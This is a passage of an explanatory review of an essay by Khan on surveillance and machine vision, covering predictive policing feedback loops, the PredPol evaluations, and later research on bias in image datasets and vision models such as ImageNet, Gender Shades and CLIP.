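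Many residents wanted the cameras. Khan reports that shop owners and customers felt safer, and some customers preferred a distant shop with a green light to a nearer one without. She also quotes a former Justice Department lawyer who called the scheme a "civil liberties nightmare". Opponents ran a campaign called "Green Chairs, Not Green Lights", which urged neighbours to sit on their porches and look out for one another. In 2019 Rashida Tlaib, a member of Congress for Detroit, suggested hiring Black analysts to examine the faces of Black suspects, because people recognise faces of their own race better. Metro Times reports that the police chief, James Craig, who is Black, called the idea racist. In September 2020 the city council voted six to three to renew the face recognition contract.

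### How a forecast can feed itself

PredPol divided a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and used its earthquake-style formula to estimate the crime rate in each. To use invented numbers, if a box normally has 0.02 burglaries a day and a burglary there yesterday adds 0.03, its estimated rate is 0.05. It then ranks above a box with a normal rate of 0.04 and no recent burglary. Police received a map of the highest-ranking boxes for each shift.

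Khan's main objection is that such a program predicts where police will go rather than where crime will happen. In a hypothetical example, districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but A starts with 11 recorded crimes and B with 10. Each day the program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, and the patrol records four that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. After ten days, A has 51 recorded crimes and B still has 10. The program's forecasts seem to come true every day, even though both districts have the same amount of crime.

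Now suppose that victims in each district also report six crimes a day. After ten days, A has 111 records and B has 70. A's share of the total now levels off at 62.5%, but A always has more records than B, and the patrol never visits B.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues proved a more general version. They modelled the records as coloured balls in an urn, with one colour for each of two districts. The program draws a ball, sends a patrol to the district of that colour, and adds another ball of the same colour if the patrol finds a crime. If one district has even slightly more crime than the other, it eventually gets almost all the patrols. Reports from residents weaken the effect but don't remove it. The paper's remedy is to count fewer of the crimes that patrols discover in places they visit often, which lets the program learn the true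 rates.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California, and compared its targets with an estimate of drug use based on a national health survey. Drug users lived all over the city, but the algorithm mainly targeted neighbourhoods where police had already recorded many drug crimes. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

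PredPol replied that it didn't forecast drug crimes, and that its inputs were the type, place and time of crimes reported to police. Khan's statement that it ran on "deeply biased arrest records" is wrong if that description is accurate. A burglary report usually starts with a victim's call rather than a patrol, so the feedback loop is weaker than it would be with arrests. Reports are still biased, because people who distrust the police call them less.

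### The end of PredPol

The company's best evidence was a field trial in Los Angeles, which its founders and colleagues published in 2015. The algorithm's boxes captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as those chosen by a police analyst, and crime fell by an average of 7.4% where patrols followed the forecasts. A later analysis of the trial, also involving the founders, found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when patrols used the algorithm's maps and days when they used the analyst's. This is some reassurance about bias, but only relative to existing policing, which may already have been biased.

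In 2023 the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 forecasts that the company had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below half a per cent. An officer following the map would almost always have found nothing. This doesn't mean the algorithm did worse than chance, because a burglary in one small box during one shift is very unlikely. The company can't easily claim that patrols had scared the burglars away, since a Plainfield police captain said the department had hardly used the software.

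Los Angeles dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing its budget. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023, when SoundThinking, the maker of the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, took over parts of the business.

### Classifying gang crimes

Khan also describes a plan to "automate the classification of gang-related crimes", which she attributes to PredPol with military funding. University researchers proposed this in *Partially Generative Neural Networks for Gang Crime Classification with Partial Information* (2018). One of them, Jeffrey Brantingham, had co-founded PredPol. They trained a network on violent crimes in Los Angeles from 2014 to 2016 to classify each as gang-related or not. It used details such as the weapon, the number of suspects and the location, along with the officer's written account. When the account was missing, the network used the other details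 to generate numbers that stood in for it. Khan calls these numbers a description of the crime that no human reads, which makes them sound more like a written report than they were.

Khan's objection still holds after the correction. The network learned from labels that police officers had assigned, so it was trained to agree with them, and a high score could not show that the officers were right. A gang label can also lengthen a prison sentence. This case, which needed no camera, is the closest thing to bad naming in the essay's account of predictive policing.

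## How was the essay received, and how does it relate to later studies of dataset bias?

Khan's essay reached readers in at least two other countries. In 2019 the Mexico City publisher diSONARE released Diego Gerard's Spanish translation, *Ver, Nombrar, Saber* (Khan, 2019), as a download. In Athens, the cultural organisation Bios reprinted the last part, "Unreadability and Being Read", in the anthology *From Social Entities To Ubiquitous Systems*. The anthology also includes texts by the philosopher Boris Groys and by James Bridle, whose *New Dark Age* Khan quotes several times.

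No substantial review of the essay has been found, and three specialist works from 2023 do not cite Khan: Kronman's *Hacking Surveillance Cameras, Tricking AI and Disputing Biases*, Bozzi's *Machine Vision and Tagging Aesthetics* and Rettberg's *Machine Vision*. Khan's website describes her work as "referenced heavily" by writers and artists, but this description covers all her writing.

Kronman searched a database of 500 creative works for art that hacks machine vision. He found that before 2010 artists mostly hacked surveillance cameras as recording devices, and afterwards they more often tried to trick the software that interprets the pictures. Khan similarly shifts her concern from being watched to being named, but there is no sign of influence between the two.

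According to the credits of Lynn Hershman Leeson's artwork *Shadow Stalker*, its lyrics include terms from Khan's "The Green Light". This must refer to the essay, whose first part has nearly that title. The borrowing isn't independent evidence of the essay's reach, because Khan curated the exhibition that commissioned the work.

### *Manual Override* and the 2026 book

That exhibition, *Manual Override*, ran at The Shed in New York until 12 January 2020, with work by five artists. Khan writes in the curatorial text that the hero of an action film stops a rogue machine by pressing a big red button. Real systems have no such button, so the exhibition explored ways to interrupt them. Interrupting a system is more active than asking questions about images, as the essay advises.

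*Shadow Stalker* combined a film about predictive policing with two interactive parts. In one, visitors typed in an email address, and the software projected personal details from the internet onto their shadow. In the other, they entered a postcode and saw its predicted risk of white-collar crime, estimated from data such as the locations of brokers, lobbyists and liquor licences. The critic Aruna D'Souza reports in *Manual Override* (2019) that Manhattan's Upper West Side scored 100%. This satirical forecast shows that someone has to choose which crimes to predict, and that police departments had not chosen fraud.

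The email search correctly found the name of D'Souza's ex-husband. It also connected her with Topeka, where she has never been, and gave the wrong year of birth. She took comfort in the mistakes as a sign that part of her remained indecipherable. Khan's essay suggests that they are a reason to worry, because an insurer might believe them. D'Souza also describes the search as a test of how predictive policing software works, although PredPol, one such program, didn't need anyone's name.

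Khan's next book on the subject, *AI Art and the Stakes for Art Criticism*, is about generated images. Khan dates it to 2026, though her SCI-Arc faculty biography gives 2025. The bookseller Schweitzer lists chapters titled "I See a Thing That Looks Like" and "Critical Translation: From Reveals to Measured Resistance", among others. Trevor Paglen also has a new book, *How to See Like a Machine*, which The Brooklyn Rail reviewed favourably in 2026. Art in America reports that he now counts generative AI, along with computer vision, as one of two great upheavals in the history of images.

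### Khan's case against training data

Khan first criticizes training data for being labeled in haste. Developers need millions of tags quickly and cheaply, she writes, so they send the work to crowds, and the results soon become too large to revise. Later research found evidence of careless labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller used trained models to find suspicious labels and asked crowd workers to check them. They estimated that at least 6% of the labels were wrong in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use to score their programs. Most mistakes of this sort can be fixed, because a second person can look at the picture and see, for example, that it shows a different kind of lizard from the one named.

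It's much less clear how a second look would help with Khan's other example. A photograph of a smirking man in a Hawaiian shirt appears above the question "Does this person look trustworthy?" She clicks "no", and admits that he reminds her of untrustworthy people. Her endnote traces the image to a 2008 student project at MIT about the lending site Prosper, so the example isn't evidence that a working product used such labels. Even so, careful raters could all agree and still be wrong, as with the crouching figure. A lender could at least check the ratings against which borrowers repaid their loans.

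Khan also mentions, without naming it, a paper that claimed to recognise criminals by their faces. This is almost certainly *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (2016) by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang. They trained classifiers on identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of whom they counted as criminals, and the best classifier was right about 89.5% of the time. Khan says the paper used cheekbone height and eye size, but Wu and Zhang singled out the curve of the upper lip, the distance between the inner corners of the eyes, and the angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth.

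The difference matters, because two of those features change when a person smiles. In *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov pointed out that the non-criminals in the paper's sample pictures seemed to be smiling slightly while the criminals frowned. Some of the non-criminals also wore white collars. The two groups of photographs came from different sources, so the network may have learned to tell the sources apart.

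Even a sound classifier with that accuracy would be useless on the street. If 4 men in every 1,000 were criminals and the program classified 90% of each group correctly, it would flag about 4 criminals and 100 innocent men.

Khan's most famous example is Google Photos, which in 2015 labelled Black people as gorillas. The photographs showed Jacky Alciné, a software developer who used the product but didn't work for Google, and a friend of his. Khan mistakenly writes that they showed African-American employees of Google and their friends. She is right that Google responded by removing the word "gorilla". The app still couldn't find gorillas when The New York Times tested it in 2023.

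Khan calls the cause "simple" and says that mostly white engineers had built training sets of mostly white faces. Two former Google employees later told The New York Times that the training images had included too few Black people, which supports the claim about the training sets. The claim about the engineers is harder to establish, and the Wired article Khan cites for the passage is about the blocked words.

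Khan concludes that a "perfect" dataset is the wrong goal, asking, "When are we ever seen perfectly?" Improving data can still be worthwhile even though nobody will ever build a perfect dataset, and Khan acknowledges that developers can check whether their systems misclassify some groups more than others.

### What better data fixed

The best-known check of that kind, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, appeared a year before the essay but is not in Khan's endnotes. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They sorted the faces by skin type, using a scale from dermatology, and ran them through three commercial programs that classify faces by gender.

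IBM's program was right 87.9% of the time overall but misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A standard set of test photographs could easily hide such a gap. In one such set that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, so a 34.7% error rate among them would lower the overall score by just 1.5 percentage points.

The companies released new versions, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested them for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives the share of faces that each program assigned to the wrong gender.

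| Program | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Within about a year of the first test, Microsoft had cut its errors on darker-skinned women by more than 90%, which is strong evidence against the view that technical repair is pointless. The results for Face++ also complicate Khan's explanation, because its developer, Megvii, is Chinese and its gap was almost the same as IBM's.

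The new versions still inferred gender from appearance and had only two labels, so no number of extra photographs could make them correct for a person whom neither label fits. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the features that guessed gender, age and emotion from faces. It had nearly closed the accuracy gap four years earlier, so accuracy on this test can't have been the only reason.

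### The people in ImageNet

*Excavating AI*, by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, came out on 19 September 2019, six months after Khan's essay. The two essays have a lot in common, most likely because Khan quotes Paglen's "Invisible Images" throughout hers. Nothing suggests that Crawford and Paglen took their ideas from Khan.

Crawford and Paglen read ImageNet's categories and looked at the pictures in them. ImageNet had more than 21,000 categories, of which 2,833 came under "person". They found a young man drinking beer labeled "alcoholic" and a child in sunglasses labeled "failure, loser". These labels are much better examples of bad naming than the imaginary tag from Khan's liquor store, because they existed and anyone could look them up.

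They also produced *ImageNet Roulette*, a website that applied a classifier trained on the person categories to visitors' selfies. It labeled some visitors with racial slurs. The demonstration was effective, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary products did the same, because most developers used the competition's 1,000 categories, and only three of those are kinds of people ("scuba diver", "baseball player" and "bridegroom").

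Michael Lyons, who co-created one of the image sets that Crawford and Paglen criticised, replied in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020). His set contains 213 photographs of ten Japanese women posing facial expressions. Lyons argued that the women had agreed to research use, and that Crawford and Paglen had exhibited their faces in Milan without asking them, while condemning engineers for taking pictures without consent. He also argued that Crawford and Paglen had misdescribed the set, which he and his colleagues made to study facial expressions. The complaint about consent is fair, but it doesn't justify labelling a child a "failure".

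The ImageNet team announced its own repairs to the dataset two days before *Excavating AI* appeared, when *ImageNet Roulette* was already online. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020), by Kaiyu Yang and colleagues, describes the work. Twelve graduate students reviewed 2,832 person categories and marked 1,593 as offensive or sensitive. The team removed these, along with about 600,000 images. Crowd workers then rated how easily each remaining word called up a picture, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 158 categories, under 6% of the original list, scored 4 or more.

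This second test resembles Khan's question of whether a name is justified, but applies it to whole categories. The result implies that about 94% of ImageNet's words for people were either objectionable or not reliably visible in a photograph, which is the strongest support for her argument in any of these studies. The team still fell short of the wide debate she wanted, because all twelve students came from one university department. The repair also couldn't change copies that people had already downloaded, or networks already trained on them.

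Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane audited a larger collection, MIT's 80 Million Tiny Images, in *Large Image Datasets: A Pyrrhic Win for Computer Vision?* (2020). It also took its nouns from WordNet, but its makers gathered the pictures through search engines and never checked most of them. Prabhu and Birhane found thousands of images labelled with racist and misogynist slurs. MIT withdrew the collection and asked researchers to delete their copies. It explained that the pictures, at 32 by 32 pixels, were too small for people to inspect reliably, which made relabelling unrealistic.

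### Captions in place of labels

Developers were already moving away from hand labelling. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them online. It scores how well any phrase fits any picture, so users can write their own list of labels after the model has been trained.

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI showed how much the choice of labels matters in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They gave CLIP photographs of faces and a list of labels that included "criminal", "thief" and several animals. It put 35% of children aged three to nine under a criminal or animal label. When the researchers added "child" to the list, without changing the model or the photographs, the figure fell to 4.3%.

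Birhane has led several audits of LAION, a public collection of the same type. In *Multimodal Datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe searched its first version, which had 400 million image-text pairs, and found that harmless words connected with women often returned pornography. *Into the LAION's Den* (2023) used hate speech detection software to compare that version with one of two billion pairs, and found that the rate of hateful text was nearly 12% higher in the larger one.

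*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), by Birhane and colleagues, then tested 14 models on portraits of people, using a list of labels like OpenAI's. Models trained on more data were less likely to label people as apes, the mistake Google Photos had made. But among the larger models, the probability of labelling a man "criminal" rose with more data, by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. Among the smaller models, these probabilities fell by 20% and 47%, so more data doesn't always make this worse. More examples can help a model distinguish people from gorillas because the difference is visible, but they can't help it recognize criminals, because a photograph of someone's face doesn't show whether they are one.

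### Models that answer in sentences

Newer models describe a picture in sentences, so they don't have to label the crouching figure as either fearful or aggressive unless an operator asks them to.

Auditors of vision-language models now have to compare whole answers. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2025), Phillip Howard and colleagues generated sets of pictures that were nearly identical except for the person's apparent race, gender or build. They asked several models the same questions about the pictures and collected over 57 million responses. The person's appearance affected how often the answers contained toxic language, stereotypes or words suggesting competence. The rates may differ for real photographs, since the pictures were synthetic, but the method isolates the effect of appearance better than a collection of ordinary photographs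 could.

Leander Girrbach and colleagues tested 22 models in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants* (2025). The models reproduced familiar gender imbalances across occupations, yet they attributed more positive traits to women and more negative ones to men. Further training reduced these differences but somewhat worsened performance on other tasks. Deleting a word from a list, as Google did with "gorilla", could not have fixed these biases in the same way.

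Training data still explains much of the bias. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach and another group of colleagues used software to draw more than 276 million boxes around people in the collection and label their apparent gender and ethnicity. They found that men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, appeared disproportionately often with text about crime. Simple counts of which words and people appeared together accounted for 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. That is a good argument for repairing datasets, and Khan gives it too little weight. But the evidence depended on having software guess the gender and ethnicity of people who had not been asked.
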